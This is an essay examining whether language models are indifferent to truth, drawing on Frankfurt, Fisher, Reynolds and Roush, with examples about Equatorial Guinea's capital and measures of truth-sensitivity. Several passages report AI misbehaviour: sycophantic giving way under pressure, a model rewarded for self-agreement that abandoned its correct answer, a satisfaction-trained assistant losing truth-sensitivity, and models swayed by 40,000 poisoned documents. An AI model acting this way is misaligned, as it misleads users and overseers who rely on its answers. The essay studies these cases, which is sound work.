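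### If the evidence in the conversation changes

A user can give the model new evidence by pasting the decree into the conversation. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes how researchers study what a model does when such evidence conflicts with what it remembers. They first ask a question alone and record the answer, such as "Malabo". Then they ask the same question after a passage that contradicts this answer. The model may repeat its remembered answer, follow the passage or do something else.

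Results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, which replaced names in an existing passage, models kept their remembered answers 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the contrary answer, they followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper also cites an experiment in which a plausible conflicting passage cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions that called for its own knowledge.

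Models do resist some false passages. *Task Matters* (2025) found that they relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible. But plausibility is an unreliable guide to truth. A genuine report that a government has moved its capital to an unfinished city in the rainforest may sound less likely than a forged report that it has moved to Bata, an existing large city. A genuine document may also be out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), old passages often led models to give outdated information even when they had apparently learned something newer.

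Models also do not seem to have one fixed way of weighing memory against evidence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which some components of a model favoured the passage and others favoured memory, but these roles could switch when the conflict became slightly stronger or weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that extra training could make models accept facts in their instructions more firmly, but these models still gave way to a user's objections more easily than models trained on documents about the same kind of claim.

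These experiments test whether a model's answer depends on the text it is given, and in most of them the facts stay the same. A model that reads the real decree and answers "Ciudad de la Paz" might answer "Bata" after reading a forgery. Its answer depends on the actual capital only if the text does too, for example because the text comes from an official archive or from a user who copies the decree accurately.

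### Reynolds on inherited and live dependence

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, examines the routes by which facts can affect an answer. Nozick's conditions concern whether the answer would change if the facts did, while Reynolds wants to explain why it would and predict where it would not. He assesses the model together with any records, tools, sensors, checkers or reviewers that can affect its output on a particular task, and calls this an arrangement. An output is answerable to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or later withdraws.

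Reynolds calls inherited dependence "derivative answerability". A model has it only if people corrected its training texts against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived training. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the results of many revisions, but the writers made those revisions to persuade an audience or follow a party line.

Live dependence, which Reynolds calls "live answerability", requires a current route by which a new mismatch can affect the answer. Such a route may still fail to correct an error. Reynolds reserves "corrective control" for arrangements that can detect and repair a new mismatch. This requires five features. The last column gives invented examples of how an assistant with a search engine could lack each feature when asked about Equatorial Guinea.

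| Feature | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the fact reach the arrangement | The search engine's pages all date from 2025 |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a mismatch | The search finds the decree, but nothing compares it with the draft answer |
| Independence of the check | The check does not merely repeat the original error | A second model trained on the same old texts approves "Malabo" |
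| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | A checker flags a long answer as wrong but does not identify the error |
| Effective uptake | The arrangement can improve the answer in time | The assistant records the mismatch but sends "Malabo" anyway |

The features must all belong to one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that checks it against a separate standard and correctly signals that the thermometer has drifted. If everyone ignores the alerts, the system has the first four features but no effective uptake, and so no corrective control.

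You can't tell from a checker's overall accuracy whether it is independent of the model it checks. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. One checker approves 15 of the wrong answers and all the right ones. Another approves only 4 of the wrong answers but rejects 11 right ones. Both make 15 mistakes, so both are 85% accurate, but the first approves 75% of the model's errors and the second approves 20%. Reynolds proposes measuring independence by this percentage, together with the number of right answers the checker rejects.

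### Why a checker used in training does not supply live dependence

During factuality training, a checker such as a test suite can provide all five features. Reynolds accepts that this is real correction and that it strengthens inherited dependence, because the reward comes from an independent standard instead of a rater's approval. But the correction covers only what the checker can test, and it ends when training does.

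Suppose developers had trained a model in 2025 against a verified list of capitals. The training would have made the model more likely to give "Malabo" as the capital of Equatorial Guinea, which was correct at the time. After January 2026 that answer was wrong, but the earlier training would still have made it more likely, and the model's answers would no longer have been checked against a list. The end of checking matters less in arithmetic because the correct answer to a sum never changes, though the model can still make mistakes on new sums.

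Post-training therefore gives the objection only limited support. Better training can make a model reflect more accurately what people had established when they wrote the texts or built the checker, but it cannot by itself let the model respond to later events.

### Search and tools as live routes

Search can connect a model's answers to the facts when training does not. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made its answers depend less on how often the fact appeared in training, although the search systems themselves still did somewhat better on well-documented facts. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) cites work in which search kept models' answers current.

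Reynolds warns that some retrieval is only "decorative". The search engine may return an old page, half of the relevant record, or a passage that resembles the question without answering it. The assistant then appears to have consulted a source, but the current fact did not influence its answer.

Tools give a model routes to other kinds of facts. For example, a model can run a program it has written and revise it if it produces an error. Each route should help mainly with tasks that need it. Reynolds proposes to test this with two sets of medical questions, one about published guidelines and one about a particular patient's current condition. Access to records should help mostly with the questions about guidelines, and a measuring instrument mostly with those about the patient. If access to records helped equally with both sets, that would count against his distinction between routes.

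How long a correction lasts also depends on how it reaches the model. If a user pastes the decree into a conversation, the model may answer correctly until the conversation ends. The next user will get "Malabo" again, unless the system stores the correction and loads it in later conversations.

### Why Reynolds does not give a single score

Reynolds ranks one arrangement above another only if it has every feature at least as fully and at least one more fully. If a and b are the levels of the five features in two arrangements, the rule is

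$$A \succ B \quad\text{if}\quad a_i \ge b_i \text{ for all } i \quad\text{and}\quad a_j > b_j \text{ for some } j$$

Adding only a working search engine to a model could move it up this ranking. But suppose one assistant has an outside expert who reliably notices errors without explaining them, and another has a checker that identifies the exact claim at fault but makes many of the same errors as the model. The rule ranks neither assistant above the other, because the expert provides more independence but the checker provides better attribution. Combining these features into a single score would require weights, and Reynolds gives no reason to choose any particular ones.

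Counting corrections would not solve the problem, because a nearly perfect system may have few errors to correct, while a poor one may correct many and still leave most of its mistakes. Reynolds therefore separates a system's capacity to correct errors from how often it uses that capacity and how often it succeeds in correcting an error when one occurs.

His account explains the three readings well. The model would have answered "Bata" in the first case because the fact would have affected its training texts. It answers "Malabo" after the decree because no information about the change reaches it, and it can answer "Ciudad de la Paz" when a user provides that information.

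There is still little evidence for the larger account. The paper proposes experiments on real systems but reports none, and its simulations only check whether the proposed analysis would work. Reynolds also concedes that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more of the relevant information, could predict many of the same results. He thinks his account is worth adopting only if it predicts new combinations of routes and tasks better than the simpler one, or helps people choose better remedies.

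### Whether dependence on testimony is second-rate

Most people who know the capital of Equatorial Guinea learned it from a teacher, a map or an article. If their answers can still depend on the facts, then a model's answers can't be disqualified merely because even a well-trained model repeats what other people found out.

Testimony also doesn't explain why the model's answer is out of date. A person who left for a remote research station in 2025, with no news since, would also name Malabo. We would call her out of date, not indifferent to where the capital is. A newspaper, which is also testimony, can correct her when she returns. A search engine that finds the same report gives a model a live route to the fact, and that route consists entirely of testimony. Testimony can therefore be inherited or live, and measurements can become outdated just as books can.

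There are better reasons to think that a model's inherited dependence is weaker than a person's. People often remember where they learned something. If the woman at the research station hears that her atlas was full of errors, she can reconsider what she read in it. Reynolds expects training on text to preserve the general patterns of a field better than the sources of particular claims, so that a model may explain a subject well but still invent a quotation or a list of authors. The reference errors that Smith and colleagues found fit this expectation, but do not show that models lose sources more readily than other rare details.

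A model may also treat repetition as confirmation. Ten reporters who visit a city independently give better evidence than ten who copy the same press release. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, one automated process produced all 40,000 documents about a falsehood, yet the documents changed the model's answers much as independent reports might have. Coordinated falsehoods can fool people too, but a reader who learned that all the documents came from one process would have a reason to discount them. When the researchers told their models that their training had included something false, most of the models' answers hardly changed.

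## Whether dependence on the facts amounts to a concern for truth

The objection's fourth premise is that a system is not indifferent to truth if its answers depend on the facts. If indifference means only that truth makes no difference to what a system says, the premise is true by definition, and even inherited dependence would answer the critics. But the critics took the word "indifference" from Frankfurt, who used it to describe a fault in a speaker. Cases simpler than language models can help show whether dependence on the facts rules out that fault.

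### Dependence without concern, and concern without dependence

The table sorts five cases by whether the statement would have been different if the facts had been different, whether its source is indifferent to truth, and whether the source is honest.

| Source of the statement | Depends on the facts? | Indifferent to truth? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer | Yes | Disputed | Does not apply |
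| A guide who always points a rival the wrong way | Yes, in reverse | No | No |
| A boy who breaks a vase and blames the cat | No | No | No |
| A speaker who checks his figures only for fear of a journalist | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A sincere woman who learned from bad schoolbooks | No | No | Yes |

A thermometer that reads 20°C would have read 25°C if the room had been that warm. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a philosophical tradition that calls this kind of dependence carrying information. On one version, a state carries the information that there is a fire if it makes a fire more probable. Smoke therefore carries that information, but nobody thinks smoke is concerned about fire. As Fisher (2024) reads Hicks, Humphries and Slater, a speaker is indifferent to truth whenever it lacks any attitude towards it. If this applies to instruments, the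 thermometer is indifferent, and the premise that dependence on the facts rules out indifference is false. If indifference takes more than a missing attitude, the thermometer is neither indifferent nor concerned, and the example supports neither side.

A guide who wants his rival to get lost sends him left when the village is on the right, and right when it is on the left. His directions depend completely on the facts. He has to know where the village is in order to mislead, so he is not indifferent to its location. He is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that dependence on the facts makes a speaker honest. Fisher imagines a model that similarly assesses its outputs and releases only the ones it finds false. She thinks this would be something like lying rather than bullshitting.

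Some liars would say the same thing whatever the facts were. A boy who has broken a vase blames the cat, and he would also have blamed the cat if it had been guilty, but he isn't indifferent to the truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter's intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". The boy is concealing it, and he would have been reporting it if the cat had broken the vase. A test that looked only at whether his words changed with the facts would wrongly classify him as a bullshitter.

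The speaker who fears the journalist is the hardest case for the premise, because his figures depend on the facts even though he may not care whether they are right. Unlike a careful speaker, he might stop getting them right if the journalist left the room. A trained language model usually answers with no scorer present, so the accuracy it gained in training does not depend on anyone being there to catch its mistakes. It would be more like this speaker if it were accurate only on questions that looked like a test.

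The woman's schoolbooks all credited the wrong person with inventing the telephone. She repeats what they taught her, and would have done so whoever had invented it. But she believes it, and would take it back if someone showed her good evidence against it. Fisher agrees that people who speak from false beliefs are not bullshitters, even if they formed those beliefs on poor evidence. Some rival definitions that Fisher lists do count speaking without adequate evidence as bullshit, but a child who trusts a schoolbook arguably has adequate evidence.

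This last case limits what the critics can infer from errors. If a model repeats the story about the Great Wall because its training texts did, that doesn't show it is indifferent to truth, since a sincere person who had read the same texts would repeat it too. But the case doesn't show that the model resembles the woman either. Her statements depend on what she takes to be true, which depends on the evidence she meets. The thermometer has nothing between the temperature and the reading that could count as taking something to be true. So one way to repair the premise is to require that a system assess the statement in the course of producing its answer.

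### Fisher's requirement that the system assess its answer

Fisher first raises a problem with calling a language model a bullshitter. A bullshitter says things, and philosophers usually hold that saying something requires an intention. Stones that happen to form the word "hi" on a beach, for example, are not a greeting. If a model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything, and then it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore leaves mental states out of her definition of "mindless bullshitting". A system does this if it answers a request for facts with a statement that it has not assessed for truth or falsity.

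Her main example concerns John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell in a pond, although she knew of no such event. It replied that Major had been chatting with guests at a country event in the summer of 1992 when he stepped too close to the edge, fell in, and came out soaked but smiling. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of the incident and that she might be confusing events. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its possible outputs, but she adds in a note that it apparently had not, because other users had still gotten false stories from the same or similar prompts.

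In any case, two replies could not have established a change, because chatbot output is partly random. If ChatGPT had invented the story half the time and denied it the other half in both months, a quarter of the people who asked once in each month would have got an invention followed by a denial. The November reply also doesn't show that ChatGPT assessed anything, because a model that denied every odd story about a politician would have given the same reply. A fairer test would include an odd story that is true, such as George W. Bush fainting in 2002 after choking on a pretzel.

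Fisher's argument still holds, because developers can add a check outside the model. A program could hold back the text, compare it with online sources, and remove or flag whatever looks wrong. Or the system could send the question to other software before the model writes an answer. Fisher's example is a plug-in that let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, a system that can work out the distance between two cities from their coordinates. She argues that ChatGPT was not bullshitting when it used the plug-in. In her view, a system that takes some account of truth is not bullshitting, even if its sources are poor or its answer is false.

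By this standard, factuality training alone may not be enough. The scorer usually isn't running when a user asks a question, so the model itself would have to do the checking. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to decline unless it recognises a name is a partial example, but it responds mainly to the name in the question, whereas Fisher's definition requires an assessment of the statement itself. Her view that models make no such assessment rests on what was known about their workings in 2024, and she qualifies it with "as far as we know". Research on internal truth representations could therefore change that conclusion under the same definition.

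Someone can assess whether a claim is true without being concerned for truth, as the speaker who fears the journalist does when he checks his figures. Likewise, a company might screen its chatbot's answers only for false claims about people who are likely to sue.

### Judging the answer instead of the process

On Wyatt's account, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) identify bullshit by flaws in the answer, such as falsity, exaggeration and false profundity, rather than by the process that produced it. They agree that models sometimes produce bullshit, but they point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth. If so, indifference to truth can't explain why some of those models' answers are still bullshit. Their approach does not require comparing a model's state of mind with a person's. It also lets them call a list of invented articles bullshit without saying the same of useful comments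 on a draft, whereas Hicks and his co-authors have to call both bullshit.

Wyatt develops this into a definition. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The definition is useful for sorting answers, but it cannot support the fourth premise, because it makes concern for truth irrelevant. It also counts some honest mistakes as bullshit. If a historian asks the woman with the bad schoolbooks who invented the telephone, her answer probably furthers none of the historian's aims, so it is bullshit, while a blind guess that happens to be right is not. Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit with a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy, suggests the opposite verdicts.

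Looking at outputs does reveal something that checking for dependence on the facts misses. Wyatt borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a visitor to a pompous French restaurant points at random to a line on the menu. The waiter tells him that the dish is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and later brings him sardines in oil. The name depends on the dish, and experienced customers can guess from it what they will get, as the menu's writer intended. It is still natural to call the name bullshit, because it makes sardines sound much grander than they are.

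The menu's writer kept track of the truth and exaggerated anyway, so bullshit in the everyday sense does not require indifference to truth. The experimental model that knew little about Leon Wildes did something similar when it filled its answer with true, supported statements about immigration law, which made the answer look fuller than it was. Showing that a model is not indifferent to truth would therefore not show that it avoids this kind of bullshit.

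Wyatt grants that defenders of a process-based account could offer a more sophisticated version than the one in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit*. It might accommodate models that track truth, and might count only some of their outputs as bullshit. He doesn't develop this version, but two examples he uses for his own account suggest how it could work. One imaginary model was trained only on medical articles and learned to answer every question directly. Another was trained on a large body of early American history and learned to answer directly only when it has information on the topic. A user asks what year Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. Wyatt expects bullshit from the medical model and an accurate answer from the history model.

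He describes the contrast in terms of what each model is disposed to produce. But the contrast comes from the process, because having the information affects whether the history model answers but not whether the medical model does. A process-based critic could say that a model bullshits whenever information about the truth plays no part in producing its answer. On that view, the same model might bullshit when it names a paper by Andrej Karpathy but not when it names Michael Jordan's sport.

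### What a tuned model's states are for

Such an account has to distinguish taking account of truth from taking account of something else. Suppose a company checks its chatbot's answers against an encyclopedia, while a political party checks its chatbot's answers against the party newspaper. Both filters compare one text with another, and Fisher's allowance for bad sources might let both count as assessing truth. Yet most people would say the company's filter checks for truth and the party's for loyalty. The difference seems to lie in the purpose of each filter.

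In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that the Frankfurtian critique of ChatGPT fails, and that the replies from Fisher and from Gunkel and Coghlan either do not answer it on its own terms or answer only part of it. He thinks that understanding why the critique fails can teach us something about what kind of functional thing a language model is. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), an article for Times Higher Education, he also calls for concepts that identify specific faults in AI output instead of blanket moral judgements.

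Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing its function, and Routledge distinguishes several models. One of his sources is the work of Houkes and Vermaas on artefacts, which ties a tool's function to the plan for using it that designers pass on to users. Another is a 1973 paper by Larry Wright, who looked at why a thing is there. In outline, X has the function of doing Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
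- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product.

In a tuned model, X could be the connection between an internal state that separates true from false and the model's choice of answer. Suppose answers produced through this connection are true more often and therefore score better with a checker, and training strengthens the connection for that reason. Then the connection exists because it makes answers true, and making answers true is its function. The case is weaker for pretraining. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means of predicting text, so that training on prediction selects for it. But a state whose function is to predict text performs that function equally well when it helps the model continue a false document.

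Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether training is enough like natural selection to give anything a function. Mutations are random, while training adjusts a model's settings to reduce its errors. They do not think this difference matters, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between pursuing it normally and abnormally. That distinction bears on the argument in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* that "hallucination" is the wrong word because the same process produces a chatbot's true and false outputs. The same muscle produces regular and irregular heartbeats, but an irregular beat is still a malfunction because of what the heart is for.

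Selection can leave it unclear which function a state has. Goldstein and Levinstein describe toads whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies. On the theory Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the states represent such objects, but someone might reply that they represent flies, since the toad eats flies. The same problem arises for a tuned model, because its states might have the function of picking out true answers or answers that the checker accepts.

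The toad's diet suggests a way to decide. A wild toad gets nothing from snapping at a windblown seed, so flies are part of the reason the state exists. If a laboratory fed its toads for every snap at a dark dot, over many generations, flies would no longer be part of the explanation. A model in training is rewarded according to its score, so truth is part of the explanation only to the extent that it affects the score. It clearly does when a proof checker scores proofs, and it does less reliably when a program compares biographies with web pages. When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, truth can stop being part of the explanation, as it did for the small model that worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer.

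RLHF is harder to classify. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that RLHF helps to ground the meaning of a model's text through the goal of pleasing the user. If so, training connects truth states to answers only where true answers please the user, and because they do. The shopping assistant trained on customer satisfaction shows what can happen where they don't. Selection-based theories therefore allow both truth and pleasing people to be part of what a tuned model's states are for, but they don't determine which takes priority when the two conflict.

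### Whether concern requires a desire

A critic could accept all this and reply that a heart is for pumping blood but does not want to pump it. People who care about the truth want to get things right. They take some trouble over it, and if one way of finding out fails, they try another. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have desires.

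Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote. Some of the best evidence of such goals in language models comes from coding agents, which have access to tools and can split a task into steps, write a program, test it, and change the plan when a test fails. By the same reasoning, a model that searched for an answer, noticed that its sources disagreed and kept looking until it had resolved the disagreement would behave as though it wanted the answer to be right.

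Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt. A user's prompt sets an agent's goals, and the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier sessions, so it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs. They also cite Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than a single ordering of goals. An agent that searches for the truth because a user asked it to may search just as thoroughly for excuses if another user asks for them.

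Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so a model could care about truth while discussing a patient's medicine and stop caring when a user tells it to play a dishonest person. Alternatively, one stable desire might explain all the varied behaviour, and the model might sometimes say things it does not believe. But their example of such a desire is pleasing the user. So even if instability is compatible with having desires, neither answer shows that models have the lasting desire for truth that the objection requires.

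The objection is only that language models have a functional concern for truth, which does not require a desire. Critics may reply that even a weather station can have a functional concern, so the standard is too weak to establish a real concern for truth.

### Whose concern it is

Skeptics can argue that any concern for truth belongs to the developers. The makers of a weather station want its display to be right, even though the station has no desires. Likewise, engineers who care about accuracy may have made a model's answers more accurate without giving the model any such concern.

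This reply is awkward for the critics because their own argument relies partly on the developers' aims. The blog post *MUST READ* (2024) quotes the sentence in which Hicks, Humphries and Slater give two reasons for calling the outputs of these programs bullshit. The first is that a program cannot care about truth, and the second is that people designed these programs to produce what look like statements of fact, with no real regard for whether they are true. If designing a program without concern for truth supports the charge, then designing it with that concern must count against the charge. To exclude the developers' aims, the critics would have to drop the second reason and rely on the first alone.

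By itself, that argument would also make an encyclopedia's entries bullshit, since an encyclopedia cannot be concerned with truth. Nobody calls them that, because the editors cared whether the entries were right. If the concern for truth behind a chatbot's answers belongs to its developers in the same way, those answers don't seem to be bullshit either.

The critics can point out that editors read an entry before they print it, while no developer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A pocket calculator is a closer comparison. Its makers never saw the sum you typed in, but they built it to display the right answer. Like them, a language model's developers can only influence an answer through how the system works, which here means whatever connection training made between the facts, the model's internal states and its answers. Where that connection fails, the developers' concern for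 truth does not make the answer any more accurate. So even if we assign the concern to the developers, we still have to ask what happens inside the model.

Defenders of the objection can add that people did not give themselves a concern for truth either. Parents scold children for lying and praise them for admitting what they did, yet we do not conclude that an honest adult's concern for truth belongs to her parents. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly against the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat statistical patterns without understanding them. Human thought also relies heavily on pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. Both arguments rely on the premise that how a system acquired a capacity does not settle what that capacity is now.

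The comparison with children has a limit. A girl who first told the truth to avoid a scolding may grow up to correct her parents, and may decide that they were wrong about what counts as a lie. A model would show a similar concern for truth if it kept to the truth when its checker was wrong. The small model that answered 0 did the opposite. OpenAI's experiment with confessions is more encouraging, but it doesn't show a concern for truth independent of the reward, because admitting a failure was also the more reliable way to earn the reward.

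Developers can also train the concern away by rewarding something else. That makes it less secure than most adults' concern for truth, but it does not show that the concern was never the model's own. People can also lose scruples they really held, for example after ten years in a dishonest trade.

### What follows for soft and hard bullshit

Soft bullshit requires indifference to truth and the absence of any intention to mislead, so whether a model can be accused of it depends on what indifference is. If indifference is the lack of any attitude towards truth, a model without attitudes is indifferent however closely its answers follow the facts. No result about training or internal states could refute the charge on this reading, but the charge would give users no reason to doubt an answer, because it would also be true of a model that never made a mistake. Fisher mentions the contrary view,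 that indifference is itself an attitude. On that view, a model without attitudes could not be indifferent, and the charge would fail even for a model that had only been pretrained.

The soft charge is more informative if indifference is a feature of how a system produces its statements. Dependence on the facts does not by itself refute the charge, because the dependence can be accidental, as it was for the lamp that lit up when rain came through the roof. The charge is false of a particular answer if information about truth guided that answer and training built or kept this guidance because it led to true answers. Some admissions of ignorance by tuned models come close to meeting these conditions, because experiments have identified internal states that control them, but the invented Karpathy reference does not. So it is wrong to call tuned models indifferent in general, though the charge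 may be true of many of their answers. Wyatt reaches a similar position by judging outputs, concluding that models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense.

Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. A speaker can have that intention and still get the facts right, as the speaker who fears the journalist may do while pretending to care about the truth. The simplest defence against the charge of hard bullshit is that models have no intentions, but anyone who argues that models really desire truth can't use it. A system that can want to be truthful can presumably also want to please while seeming sincere. A model that had the stable desire Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, and that made statements it did not believe, would come close to hard bullshit.

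Hicks, Humphries and Slater based their case that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit on its function of passing for a human speaker, and defenders can answer in the same terms with a selection-based theory of function. Training that rewards a model for admitting ignorance or reporting its own failures selects against passing off a guess as knowledge, while raters who prefer a confident manner select for it. The charge of hard bullshit therefore depends on what a model conveys about itself, such as how sure it is and whether it has checked, and a model could mislead its users about that even if it got nearly every fact right.

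## Whether truth-sensitivity comes in degrees

Nozick's conditions are either met or not, but models do much better on some subjects than on others. If truth-sensitivity comes in degrees, a model might be sensitive enough that it isn't indifferent to the truth, but not enough for users to rely on it.

### Tracking the truth with probabilities

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2005), in *Tracking Truth*, replaced Nozick's conditionals with conditional probabilities. With answers in place of beliefs, her conditions are

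$$P(A(p) \mid p) > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\neg A(p) \mid \neg p) > s$$

The expression on the left is the probability that the model gives p as its answer if p is true, and the one on the right is the probability that it does not give p as its answer if p is false. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing Roush's book *Tracking Truth*, reports that Roush sets both thresholds at 0.95. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, later let each threshold depend on how bad that kind of error is for the person judging. Someone using a chatbot for a pub quiz could set them low, while a nurse checking a dose would set them high.

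Roush prefers probabilities because Nozick's conditionals depend on the situations most similar to the actual one, and those can be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose you are looking at a tree. It might not have been there because landscapers had removed it, or because a freak cosmic ray had vaporised it and taken its place, looking exactly like a tree. The cosmic ray case is physically closer to the actual situation and would fool you, but it is too improbable to cast doubt on what you know. Conditional probability weights every way the claim could be false by how likely it is.

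A model can be more truth-sensitive about one country's capital than another's. In December 2025, a model would have said correctly that the capital of Equatorial Guinea was Malabo. Suppose that if this had been false, there was a 90% chance that the president had just signed the decree moving the capital, earlier than he actually did, and a 10% chance that the capital had always been elsewhere. The model would still have said "Malabo" after an early decree, but not if its training texts had always named another city. The probability that it would have avoided the false answer is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A recent move is much less likely for Paris, so the chances might be 20% and 80%, which gives 0.8.

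These weights are invented, and it is unclear whose estimates should replace them. Arló-Costa objects that Roush never specifies whose probabilities she means, and that conditional probabilities address a different question from the conditionals they replace. The formula also fails for claims that could not have been false, such as 7 + 5 = 12. For logical truths, Roush asks instead whether a person's beliefs respect the logical relations between claims. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, argues that her theory makes knowledge too easy, because it also counts as knowledge whatever follows from beliefs that track the truth. He suggests that tracking might work better as part of a theory of evidence.

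These problems matter for defining knowledge but less for testing a model, because researchers can give it a fixed list of true and false claims, which can include sums, and count how often it affirms each kind.

### Affirming more truths with less sensitivity

A simple measure, used here only as an illustration, subtracts one of these rates from the other:

$$D = P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{true}) - P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{false})$$

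Statisticians use the same calculation to judge medical tests. A system that affirms every truth and no falsehood scores 1, and one that affirms truths and falsehoods at the same rate scores 0. The guide who always points his rival the wrong way scores −1. The table compares two imaginary systems.

| System | Affirms a true claim | Affirms a false claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
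| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The eager system affirms more truths than the cautious one, but mainly because it affirms almost everything. A claim's truth has twelve times as much effect on whether the cautious system affirms it. Training on customer satisfaction made the shopping assistant more like the eager system, reducing this effect from 0.76 to 0.30.

A more accurate judge can be less truth-sensitive. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* describes a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. Jones checks each widget with a detector that is wrong three times in a thousand, while Smith approves every widget without looking. In a million widgets, Smith makes 1,000 errors and Jones makes about 3,000. But Smith approves all 1,000 defective widgets, and Jones approves only about three. The difference between the rates at which they approve good and defective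 widgets is 0 for Smith and 0.994 for Jones.

Smith's accuracy also depends on how many of the widgets are defective. If half of a batch of 10,000 were defective, he would be wrong 5,000 times and Jones about 30 times. For the same reason, a model that affirms nearly everything can do well on a test where most claims are true.

Roush uses this reasoning to explain why courts hesitate to convict people on statistics alone. Suppose a video shows 24 of 25 hooded prisoners attacking a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. Convicting all 25 would give the right verdict in 96% of the cases, but it would be certain to convict the innocent man.

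She measures the strength of evidence by dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them. This gives about 1.06 for the eager system and 7 for the cautious one, which ranks them in the same order. But a nearly silent system that affirmed 10% of truths and 1% of falsehoods would have a ratio of 10 and a difference of only 0.09. If half the claims were true, a listener could expect 51% of the eager system's affirmations to be true, 88% of the cautious system's, and 91% of the nearly silent system's. The ratio is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an affirmation, while the difference shows how much a claim's truth affects whether the system affirms it.

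Sensitivity can also weaken over a chain of reasoning. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of not believing a premise if it is false, and a 95% chance of not believing the conclusion without the premise. Roush calculates that the chance of avoiding a false conclusion is at least about 90% after one step, 86% after two and 81% after three. If these figures apply to a model that reasons in steps, strong sensitivity about its starting facts does not guarantee equally strong sensitivity about its conclusion.

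### What a single number hides

Suppose a test contains 100 claims about capitals, 90 of them true, and 100 claims about scholarly references, 10 of them true. A model affirms every claim about capitals and rejects every claim about references. It therefore affirms 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, a difference of 0.80. Yet the model has only learned which subject has more true claims, and within each subject, truth makes no difference to its answers. Test results therefore have to include both the range of subjects on which a model is sensitive to truth and how sensitive it is within each one.

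Probes weakened when statements contained typos. A test that included each question only once, in tidy English, would miss this kind of weakening.

A model can also score highly without responding to new facts. A model that had memorised the right answer to every question would score 1, and would keep giving the same answers after the facts changed. Reynolds compares two ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A regularly checked laboratory instrument could produce it, and a text-only model could produce it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases and may be true in both, but only the instrument's reading would change with the sample.

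Finally, neutral questions do not show whether truth has priority over competing aims. Reynolds points out that a sycophantic system can track its raters' approval very accurately, which makes it highly sensitive to approval instead of truth.

The next table compares four kinds of speaker on these five dimensions. The comparisons are rough because the findings come from different tests and the column for people is based mostly on everyday cases.

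| Dimension | Pretrained model | Tuned chat model | Model with search and tools | Careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | Best on facts that many training texts record | Still weaker on rare facts, but some models decline many questions they would get wrong | Depends less on how often training texts record a fact | With background text, people did best on rarely recorded facts |
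| Strength within a subject | Small models often failed to prefer truth to a consistent error | One reward more than halved wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones | A plausible false passage can sharply reduce accuracy | Can sincerely repeat an error from a bad schoolbook |
| Stability under rewording | No separate result | Can give an outdated answer freely but choose the current one from a list | No separate result | Typos may confuse people too |
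| Openness to new facts | Only through text in the prompt | Only through text in the conversation | Through current records, if the search finds them and the model uses them | Through news, and by reconsidering what a discredited source said |
| Priority over competing aims | Continues a false document with more falsehoods if that is likelier | Under pressure, leading models of early 2025 contradicted their usual answers in 27% to 63% of cases; one 2026 model scored 95% for honesty | No separate result | Can give way to kindness and still care about truth |

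Adding search makes a model more open to new facts but also exposes it to false passages it might otherwise have resisted. Reynolds's rule for ranking arrangements therefore does not automatically place a model with search above the same model without it. The ranking depends on whether the questions concern recent events or settled facts, and on who wrote the pages the search finds.

### Whether indifference comes in degrees too

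Even if truth-sensitivity comes in degrees, indifference to truth may not, because a model might count as indifferent only if it has no truth-sensitivity at all.

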